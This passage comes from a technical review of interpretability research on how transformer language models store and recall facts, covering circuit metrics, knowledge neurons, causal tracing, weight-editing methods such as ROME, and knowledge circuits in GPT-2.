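$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(G) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{F(G \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(G) - F(\varnothing)}$$

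The ideal faithfulness is 1, meaning the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer. The ideal completeness is 0, meaning that removing the circuit eliminates the behaviour.

The four-edge circuit in the toy model has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0. In the example with two interchangeable heads, a circuit that contains only one of them also has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is 1, the worst possible score, because the other head still produces the answer when the circuit is removed. Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of completeness, which compares the circuit and the model after removing any subset of the circuit's heads from both. The formula above corresponds to removing all of them.

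Researchers sometimes judge a new method by how many components its circuits share with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this can mislead, since EAP circuits overlapped heavily with the manually found ones but failed to reproduce the behaviour on some tasks. A missing edge reduces the overlap only slightly, even if the whole circuit depends on it.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Yao and colleagues, and later Ou and colleagues, use "completeness" for how well a circuit performs on its own, which most other researchers call faithfulness. High completeness is a good result in their papers but a bad one under the formula above. Their experiments therefore show how much of a factual answer the circuit can produce alone, but not whether the rest of the model could produce it too.

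## How a model recalls a stored fact

In the indirect-object task, the answer is already in the prompt, and the attention heads only have to find and copy it. The prompt "The official language of France is" contains a subject (France) and a relation (official language), but the model must supply the attribute, "French", from its weights. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several accounts of how it does so. The accounts differ on whether a fact is stored in one place or many, and on whether an MLP layer looks it up or an attention head extracts it.

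### MLP layers as key-value memories

The oldest of these accounts starts from single neurons. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. An attention head also has keys and values, but it computes them from the prompt, while those of an MLP layer are weights learned in pretraining. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron is therefore a small memory. Its key detects a pattern in the text, and its value promotes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

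"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested the idea in its title on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

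The evidence about values is weaker. Geva, Schuster and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 they almost never matched, and in the upper layers the rate rose to only 3.5%, though that is still nearly 9,000 times the rate for random guesses. The test relies on the same assumption as the logit lens, that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer, so it may miss some of what the lower layers store.

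A single neuron rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

None of these patterns was a fact like "the capital of Ireland is Dublin". Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took that further step, which *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes as an ambitious one. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and 27,738 facts, each phrased in several ways. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ and averaged the gradient of the right answer's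 probability $P$:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\big)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

EAP-IG later used the same idea for edges. Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of a fact, to discard those that respond to the wording.

This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. That average is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the cut-off was adjusted until the average fell between two and five. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the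 probability by 1.5%.

A handful of neurons can clearly affect the model's recall of a fact, but the answer kept 71% of its probability without them. Dai and colleagues found most of the knowledge neurons in the top layers, partly because they examined only the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer. Their method could not detect neurons that act at the position of "Ireland".

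### Causal tracing, and why it doesn't say where to edit

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method that covers every position, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, researchers save every activation. In the second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model usually loses the answer. The third run repeats the second, noise included, but restores one saved activation $h$ at one layer and position. The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

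$$\text{effect}(h) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise},\ h\ \text{restored}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

Among the MLP layers, those in the middle of the model had the strongest effects, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts, and they changed facts the model recalled by editing the weights of one of these layers.

A year later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Peter Hase and colleagues, showed that researchers can also change a fact by editing weights where tracing does not locate it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited spot.

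The toy model makes this less surprising. Suppose noise wipes out the value on the France axis, so the probability of "French" falls from 0.86 to 0.5. Restoring the vector at "France" brings the probability back to 0.86, and so does restoring the output of the head or of the neuron. Causal tracing gives all three the maximum score because it finds places that the information passes through, but only the neuron's weights store the link between France and French.

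An edit can change a model's answer by outweighing the old fact rather than removing it. If someone changes the head's OV part so that it also writes 3.6 on the Paris axis whenever it attends to "France", the toy model answers "Paris" with probability 0.86, but the neuron still adds 1.8 for "French".

### Enriching the subject and extracting the attribute

This mismatch led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how the attribute reaches the output. They studied the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 factual prompts that it answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it continues with "Apple".

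Only attention heads can move information between positions, so researchers blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier ones by setting the scores to $-\infty$, which makes the softmax weights zero. They blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer may still cross in a neighbouring one. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation apparently reaches the last position before information about the subject.

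When the logit lens was applied to the last token of the subject "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across subjects, the share of the top 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The share for the average of the subject's token embeddings was 4.1% in GPT-2. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers therefore add much of what the model stores about a subject such as Iron Man, whether or not the prompt requires it.

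The last step is to pick out one attribute. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the combined output of the attention heads in at least one layer had the final answer as its top token at the last position. The same was true of MLP layers in 31.3% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the heads' rate to 30.2%. Replacing the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers reduced that rate by up to half, so the heads depend on the enrichment.

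The account that follows has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes.
2. Heads bring the relation to the last position.
3. Heads in later layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

In the third step, a head's OV part is fixed, so a head that attends to "France" cannot copy the language for one prompt and the capital for another unless the vector at "France" differs. The relation can only change the queries, and through them how strongly each head attends to the subject. The model could still answer selectively if some heads specialised in languages and others in capitals, with the query at the last position determining which of them attend to "France".

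Geva, Bastings and colleagues also looked for facts in the heads' weights. They computed each head's OV table, which maps input tokens to output tokens, and checked whether the attribute was among the top ten entries for any token of the subject. At least one head had such an entry for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, the entries were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds. This contradicts the view that only MLP layers store facts. However, the tables describe what a head does to raw embeddings, and in the running model it receives enriched vectors instead.

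### Adding up weak contributions

Chughtai and colleagues (2024) argued in *Summing Up the Facts* that recall is a sum of several independent contributions, none of which may be enough alone. The three-step account, by contrast, suggests a chain in which one decisive step delivers the answer. As in the path expansion, a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could separate what a head takes from the subject and what it takes from the relation. Some heads respond mainly to the subject or mainly to the relation, and some combine separate contributions from both.

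In an invented example of how this can work, the vocabulary is "French", "German", "Paris" and "Berlin". Heads that read the relation add 2 to the logit of every language, and heads that read the subject add 2 to the logit of every word associated with France.

| Contribution | French | German | Paris | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the relation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From the subject | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
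| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With only one of the two contributions, "French" ties with another token at a probability of 0.44. No component in this model combines France with language. Adding the two contributions is enough to favor "French", because the softmax turns added logits into multiplied odds.

The additive model differs from the original toy model, whose neuron activates only when both inputs are present. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the relation. "French" then stays well ahead of "German" in the additive model, but the toy model no longer prefers "French" at all. Real models may use both mechanisms. The normalisation errors that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small may also affect the estimates.

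### Looking up athletes' sports

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to trace one narrow kind of fact down to the neurons. They prompted Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, for the sport each of 1,500 athletes plays (baseball, basketball or American football). They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, and put a worked example about golf before each question.

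Names make a good test because different people can share a first name or surname. Suppose Alan Cole and Brian Dunn play baseball, while Alan Dunn and Brian Cole play basketball. If the model gave each part of a name a score and called a positive total "baseball", Alan + Cole and Brian + Dunn would both have to be positive, and Alan + Dunn and Brian + Cole both negative. But each pair of totals adds up to Alan + Brian + Cole + Dunn, which can't be both positive and negative, so no set of scores works. To look up an arbitrary list of people, the model therefore needs a nonlinear step that recognises the full name, however well addition combines a subject with a relation later on.

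Working backwards from the output, the team reduced the model to three stages:

| Stage | Parts of the model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | embeddings and layers 0 and 1 | gather the parts of the name at its last token |
| Lookup | MLP layers 2 to 6 | turn the name into a vector from which the sport is easy to read |
| Extraction | a few later heads, above all head 20 in layer 16 | carry the sport to the last position of the prompt |

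To test extraction, they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name's last token with a fixed linear readout built from that head's OV part and the unembedding weights for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The same readout was already right about 90% of the time at layer 6.

The rest of the prompt made little difference to the lookup. The readout still recovered the sport fairly well when the model was given only the athlete's name. The model thus looks up the sport before the prompt indicates that one is needed, which fits the enrichment step that Geva, Bastings and colleagues found. Citing the work on additive recall, the team suspected that the golf example mainly raises the logits of all sports. Heads after the first two layers did not matter much for lookup either. With both the context and those heads removed, the simplified circuit reached up to 94%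 accuracy if it included enough MLP layers, and 85% if it stopped at layer 6. Random guessing among three sports would give about 33%.

For two-token names, even the concatenation stage roughly added one vector for the first name to another for the last. This narrowed the problem to five MLP layers with a simple input and a simple output.

The attempt stalled at the lookup layers. The circuit shows what goes into these layers and what comes out, but not which neurons recognise which athlete, or how. The team had expected difficulty, because they chose the task to study superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that this applies here. She expects superposition in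 the residual stream, but thinks that having it in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If she is right, the lookup layers may be easier to interpret than the team assumed, though no one has yet interpreted them for these athletes.

### Many neurons, mostly on related concepts

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied single neurons in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November. They argue that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it adds to the residual stream. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

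Researchers traced facts through the model and found that they usually had to change many neurons before it got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to that fact. They suggest that several interpretable paths lead to the answer, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28, which adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. The resulting activation can be negative, in which case the neuron adds its vector in reverse. This neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so the reversed vector is the one that matters. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

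This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a neuron holds one fact. The neuron looks more like a component shared by various facts whose answer is "John". The finding may still be consistent with the tiny overlap that Dai and colleagues measured between facts with different relations, since two facts picked at random seldom have the same answer. But it suggests that the overlap between facts may depend on their answers as well as their relations.

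Two things could explain why many neurons have to be changed. One is that each neuron makes a small contribution and the contributions add up. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 4 logits, and ten neurons each add 0.5 to its score. If these are the only two candidates, removing one neuron lowers the right answer's probability from 0.982 to 0.971, and it takes nine removals to make the answer wrong. The other is that the model has backups, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small, so removing copies changes nothing until the last one is gone. Researchers can distinguish the two by removing larger and larger sets of neurons and checking whether the answer's lead shrinks steadily or stays level and then collapses.

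Finding related neurons behind the answer "French", such as those for France, Europe and languages, makes the computation much less mysterious than finding a random assortment would. But a researcher could know what every neuron contributes and still not know how the earlier layers recognised the subject, the step the DeepMind team could not work out.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, as the Paris edit did on a smaller scale in the toy model. This is another reason not to treat a changed answer as proof that someone has found where a fact is stored.

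### Which disagreements remain

The evidence now clearly suggests that a fact is stored at many sites rather than one. Early results already pointed this way: BERT kept most of its confidence without its knowledge neurons, and the lookup for athletes took several MLP layers. The 2026 study found that many neurons contribute to a fact in a modern model too. Causal tracing can still identify a region that much of the relevant information passes through, but it cannot establish that a particular layer is the only place the fact is stored.

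The region also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families and reports that early MLP layers play the key role in GPT-style models such as those Meng and colleagues studied, while attention layers matter more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. A claim about where transformers in general store facts therefore needs evidence from more than one family.

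Lookup and extraction are compatible because they happen at different stages. In both GPT-2 and Pythia, MLP layers look up attributes at the subject's last token, and later attention heads carry the relevant one to the prompt's last token. The additive account can also be true, because it mainly concerns how contributions from the subject and the relation combine there.

How much factual information the heads themselves store is less clear. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that just before extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average when they applied the logit lens to the subject's vector. They inferred that the heads play a significant part in promoting it over other candidates. The athlete study suggests a smaller role, because the sport was already present at the name's last token and one head's fixed linear map was enough to turn it into the right logit. The logit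 lens can miss information written in a direction that only the head's OV part translates, so a low rank does not show that the head supplied the fact. But the athlete study covered only three sports, and its result may not carry over to the thousands of attributes in the GPT-2 prompts.

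## Knowledge circuits in GPT-2: the experiments

Most research on factual recall has looked at one kind of component, or one step, at a time. Yao and colleagues instead searched a model's whole computation graph for the attention heads, MLP layers and connections it needs to answer a factual prompt. They ran each resulting circuit on its own to see how much recall remained, then used the circuits to study edited facts, wrong answers and prompts that contain examples.

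### Models, facts and method

The experiments mainly used GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, with a smaller set on TinyLLAMA, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that follows the design of Meta's Llama models. The facts came from a dataset by Evan Hernandez and colleagues that covers 47 relations: 26 factual ones such as a country's capital, 8 about common sense such as the colour of a fruit's inside, 6 linguistic ones such as an adjective's opposite, and 7 about social bias such as the gender people associate with an occupation. The relations differ greatly in size, with 994 facts about people's mothers but only 24 about the official languages of countries.

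For each relation, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from a validation set of facts that the model already got right. Ou and colleagues point out that this leaves open how a model acquires such facts. Yao and colleagues searched for the circuits with their version of ACDC, using zero ablation and thresholds $\tau$ of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The search took one to two days per relation in GPT-2 medium.

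The threshold limits the damage from removing each edge but not the total. At a threshold of 0.01, removing one edge can cut the probability of the answer by at most 1%, but 300 such cuts could reduce it to $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of its original value. If each head and each MLP layer counts as one node, GPT-2 medium has about 81,000 edges, so many small losses can add up. A finished circuit can therefore fail even on the facts it was built from.

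The score for a finished circuit is Hit@10, the share of facts for which the right answer is among the model's ten highest-ranked tokens:

$$\text{Hit@10} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{rank}_i \le 10)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test facts, and $\text{rank}_i$ is the rank of the right answer for fact $i$. The paper's formula instead divides by $|V|$, defined there as the vocabulary size. This must be a mistake, because with 50,257 tokens and a dozen facts, no score could exceed 0.0003.

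Hit@10 is a lenient test. When the question is about the language of France, a model passes even if it ranks "German" and "Spanish" above "French", as long as "French" is in the top ten.

### From "France" to "French"

The example that Yao and colleagues describe in most detail is "The official language of France is" in GPT-2 medium. In their notation, L14H7 is head 7 in layer 14, and MLP 17 is the MLP layer in layer 17. The counting starts at zero, so the model's 24 layers run from 0 to 23. (One of their captions counts the layers of heads from one, which doesn't match the rest of the paper.)

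Two types of head stand out. A mover head attends from the last position to the subject and carries information back from it. A relation head attends to the words that name the relation, here "language", and promotes tokens related to it. Yao and colleagues also found heads that attend to both the subject and the relation, and these mostly behaved like mover heads.

| Component | Type | What it does at the last position |
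|---|---|---|
| L7H14 | relation head | promotes names of languages, such as "Arabic", and feeds into L14H7 |
| L14H13 | relation head | attends to "language" and promotes tokens such as "language" and "Language" |
| L14H7 | mover head | attends to "France" and already promotes "French" |
| MLP 17 | MLP layer | combines the outputs of L14H13, L14H7 and a third head, and lifts "French" to first place |
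| L18H14 | relation head | strengthens "French" further |
| L20H6 | mover head | strengthens "French" further |

L14H7 also has an edge straight to the output, so it contributes to the answer both directly and through MLP 17. Its most important input is L7H14. Yao and colleagues guess that L7H14 signals that the answer should be a language and thereby activates the mover head.

L14H7 could carry either the subject or the answer to the last position. In the first case, which Ang Lv and colleagues had proposed for similar prompts, the head copies "France" and a later MLP layer turns it into "French", as in the toy model. In the second, the vector at "France" already contains "French" when the head reads it, and the head copies "French".

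Yao and colleagues favour the second and call L14H7 an extracting head, after the extraction step that Geva, Bastings and colleagues described. Their reasons are that the head's own output, read with the logit lens, already contains "French", and that the probability of "France" at the last position stays close to zero in every layer. If the head simply copied the subject, that probability should rise.

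The first reason is stronger than the second, because MLP 17 could still read a copy of "France" that the logit lens misses. To test whether L14H7 extracts the answer, one could switch off MLP 17 and replace the head's output with its output on a prompt about Italy. If the head extracts the answer, "Italian" should still become more likely.

The example differs in one respect from the earlier account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, who placed extraction in the later layers. Here the rank of "French" improves gradually throughout the early and middle layers, until MLP 17 moves it to first place.

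Removing single heads had effects that fit the division of labour. "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely without the mover head, while removing the relation head shifted the model towards words such as "a" and "that". One would expect this if the relation makes language names in general more likely and the subject singles out one of them, as in the additive account of *Summing Up the Facts*.

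In TinyLLAMA, the circuit for "The mother tongue of Thierry Mugler is" also contains heads whose output includes "French" (L15H3 and L17H19). But TinyLLAMA has fewer such heads, and the right answer rises sharply within a few layers. Yao and colleagues suspect this is because the models differ in their capacity to store knowledge, but they did not test that explanation.

They also report that circuits in GPT-2 medium contain a larger share of the components in the lower layers, where they think the model extracts general information. But many of these components may be there only because zero ablation favours general-purpose ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the example of heads that pass along information about word positions.

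### How well the circuits work alone

The main results cover 14 relations in GPT-2 medium. Yao and colleagues built each circuit on the validation facts, then tested it on other facts with the same relation.

| Relation | Edges | Validation: circuit | Test: full model | Test: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective antonym | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| First letter of a word | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
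| Last letter of a word | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Category of an object | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Work location | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Capital of a country | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
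| Religion guessed from a name | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Age guessed from an occupation | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender guessed from an occupation | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Birthplace guessed from a name | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| **Average** | | **0.73** | **0.44** | **0.47** |

On the validation facts, the full model scores 0.98 on average and the circuits score 0.73. Yao and colleagues say that the circuits take up less than 10% of the graph, and based on a count of 81,000 edges, the share is between 0.1% and 0.7%. The circuits keep about three quarters of the model's score with very few of its connections, which is a substantial result even on a lenient test.

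Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every relation. This is a weak baseline, since setting more than 99% of a model's edges to zero at random would almost certainly break it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests 75 circuits more strictly, in several models including Pythia. Each circuit beat 100 random ones, and removing it from the full model cut accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. Yao and colleagues did not report removing a whole knowledge circuit.

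On the test facts, the average score rose slightly, from 0.44 for the full model to 0.47 for the circuits. But the circuits scored higher than the model on only five relations, lower on four and the same on five. Across the nine relations that did not improve, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.42. On one of those nine, the capital of a country, the model and the circuit both scored zero, so the test gives no information about that circuit.

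The worst case is fruit colour, where the score fell from 0.93 to 0.13. The circuit scored only 0.20 even on its own validation facts. The pruning may have made too many small cuts, or recalling fruit colours may require more than 433 edges.

Some of these numbers rest on very few facts. The dataset has 24 countries with their languages, and Yao and colleagues made the test and validation sets equally large, so there are at most 12 test facts. If there are 12, the rise from 0.16 to 0.75 means that the full model passed the test for two countries and the circuit passed it for nine.

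### Why some circuits beat the full model

Yao and colleagues found the improvements striking. They suggest that these circuits contain the relevant knowledge and that noise from the model's other components normally interferes with it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeat the idea more cautiously in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, as a possibility.

A circuit could plausibly outperform its full model, since the pruning rule discards edges that work against the right answer. Circuits for other tasks have also done so. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 with an average logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model.

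*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes larger gains in a transformer trained to find formulas that fit data. On 100 examples where the full model did not have the right operation among its top three guesses, isolated circuits recovered up to 23.2%, depending on the operation. The circuits could not do worse than the full model on these examples, because it had failed on all of them. A fair comparison would also count the examples that the full model gets right but the circuits get wrong.

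There is a simpler explanation for the GPT-2 results. Four of the five relations that improved have a country or a language as the answer, and there are few common ones. If a circuit always ranked the same ten languages highest, including English, French, Spanish and Arabic, it would pass for any country whose official language is one of them, without recalling anything about the country. The full model might do worse on this test because some of its top ten places go to words like "the" and "a", which can also follow "The official language of France is".

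The circuit in the France example has parts that could behave this way. L7H14 promotes several languages, and removing the mover head makes languages other than French more likely outputs.

This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Adjectives have many different opposites, so no fixed list of ten words would give the antonym circuit its score of 0.40. The circuit for capitals passed on every validation fact, and if there were 12 of them, a fixed list of ten cities would have missed at least two. The circuits for fruit colour and occupational gender did worse than the full model, even though both have a small set of possible answers.

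The full model's low scores are puzzling. In an appendix to the paper, which uses the same top-ten standard, GPT-2 medium gets all 24 facts right for the languages of countries and 29 of 31 for birthplaces guessed from names, yet the full model's test scores for these relations are 0.16 and 0.07. The prompts may explain the gap, since Hernandez and colleagues included worked examples in theirs and Yao and colleagues did not. If the appendix better reflects what the model can recall, both circuits recall less than the full model.

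So the improvements are not good evidence that a circuit holds knowledge that the rest of the model obscures. The published scores don't include stricter tests, such as requiring the right answer to rank first or comparing each circuit with a fixed list of the ten most common answers. They also don't show whether changing "France" to "Germany" in the prompt changes the circuit's top prediction from "French" to "German".

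### What an edit does to a circuit

Yao and colleagues next compared two ways of changing what a model recalls. Both change the weights of one MLP layer. The first, ROME, is the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing. It treats the layer's output weights $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k^*$, which represents the subject, to a value, which represents what the model has stored about it. To insert a new value $v^*$, it changes the weights to

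$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk^*)\,u^\top, \qquad u^\top k^* = 1$$

Given the subject's key $k^*$, the layer now outputs exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $(u^\top k)(v^* - Wk^*)$, which is small if $k$ is nearly orthogonal to $u$. The second method, FT-M, trains the layer on the new answer by gradient descent.

The main example is the prompt "Platform Controller Hub was created by", which should be completed with "Intel". The original GPT-2 medium gave "Intel" a probability close to zero. Its mover head L15H3 attended to "Controller" and output the same word.

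After a ROME edit in layer 0, the same head output "Intel" instead. ROME had put the new information at the subject's position, and the existing mover head carried it to the end of the prompt, where "Intel" ranked first by layer 15. After an FT-M edit in layer 0, the MLP layer itself produced a logit above 10 for "Intel", which immediately ranked first.

The difference persisted when Yao and colleagues edited layers 6, 12 and 18. With FT-M, the new answer jumped to the top rank at the edited layer, while with ROME it took a few more layers to get there. So ROME appears to use the model's normal route for recalling a fact, while FT-M mostly bypasses it.

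As a side effect of both edits, the models also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server, a Microsoft product. In a talk about the paper, Yao and colleagues attribute this error to mover heads for other facts picking up the edited information. For ROME, the formula suggests how this could start. If the key for "Windows Server" overlaps with $u$, part of the new value also appears at that subject, where a mover head can extract it.

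Yao and colleagues conclude that edits may leave the stored knowledge unchanged and only add a signal to the circuit. This fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that an edit can succeed in a layer where causal tracing does not locate the fact. It would also help explain why edited models often fail on questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step.

### Wrong answers, reversed facts and examples in the prompt

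Circuits might also show where a wrong answer comes from. Given "The official currency of Malaysia is called", GPT-2 medium answers "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". According to Yao and colleagues, before layer 15 both words build up at the last position, and then the mover head L15H10 selects the wrong one. "Ringgit" rises again in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to overtake "Malaysian". They report that in other errors, too, the circuit either lacked an effective mover head or had one that selected the wrong information.

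I find the Malaysia case less convincing than it first appears. "Malaysian" could be the start of "Malaysian ringgit", which would be correct. The paper also doesn't report correcting the output of L15H10 to see whether "Ringgit" then becomes the top prediction, so the head may be only one of several causes.

Later research has continued to examine circuits for signs of model errors. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses knowledge circuits to study overshadowing, in which one piece of knowledge crowds out another that the prompt calls for. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a detector trained on activations inside a circuit to flag statements that are probably false. Such a detector could work even if the circuit did not cause the errors, as long as its activations differed when errors occurred.

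Yao and colleagues also studied facts in both directions, because a model that can complete "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A". They chose facts linking superheroes to people, using only those the model recalled in both directions. About 70% of the components in one direction's circuit also appeared in the other's, and both circuits had the same mover heads. Because the model could recall all of these facts both ways, the result does not explain why recall usually fails in one direction.

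Yao and colleagues' clearest causal test concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-2 sometimes answers correctly only when the prompt includes an example such as "The comparative form of small is smaller". The circuit they built for the prompt with the example contained attention heads that were missing from the circuit for the prompt without it. These heads attended mainly to the example and behaved like induction heads. The researchers then switched off these heads and, for comparison, randomly chosen ones.

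| Relation | Full model | Without the new heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 62.2 | 32.6 | 58.2 |
| Sentiment of a word | 89.0 | 55.5 | 88.6 |
| Phase of a substance | 78.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Gender guessed from an occupation | 87.0 | 59.5 | 86.5 |
| Person's occupation | 35.2 | 23.3 | 31.6 |

Removing the new heads reduced the model's performance on each relation by between a third and a half. Removing random heads reduced it much less, so the new heads matter when the prompt contains an example. A tougher comparison would have removed other heads that attend to the example but are not in the circuit. Since the model kept at least half its performance, other parts of the network must also contribute.

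### Using circuits to make edits

If a model recalls a fact through a circuit, knowing the circuit should help researchers change the fact. Two later methods try to use circuits to edit facts, and they focus on questions that use the new fact as one step. For example, after an edit changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from American to British, a model should name London as the capital of his country.

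Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, wrote training questions that force a model to use the new fact in different parts of the network. One question states which colours three people are wearing and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another lists the pages on which a book mentions various countries and asks for the page with the person's country. They then used these questions to train small updates to all layers of the model.

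With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 57.3% of multi-step questions correctly on a standard benchmark, compared with 17.6% with ROME and 27.6% after the same kind of training on the fact alone. The method also did best on the individual steps, with 90.6% correct against 86.8% for ROME. But the researchers used circuits only to decide what kind of questions to write. The gain could come from practice with the new fact, in which case it would be weak evidence that the circuits are right.

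Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, put circuits to a more direct test. Their method, MCircKE, finds a circuit for each edit with EAP-IG, keeps the highest-scoring edges (4,000 in GPT-2 large) and trains only the weight matrices that belong to the circuit. In 1,000 cases with GPT-2 large, they varied which weights the training could change:

| Weights open to change | Correct when asked directly (%) | Correct on multi-step questions (%) |
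|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| The whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| All MLP layers | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| The same number of random edges | 26.4 | 15.1 |

This is the best evidence so far that circuits are useful for editing. Editing the circuit worked much better than editing random edges, suggesting that the search found places where a change has more effect. Editing the MLP layers alone worked less well, which fits the view that recall also depends on attention heads.

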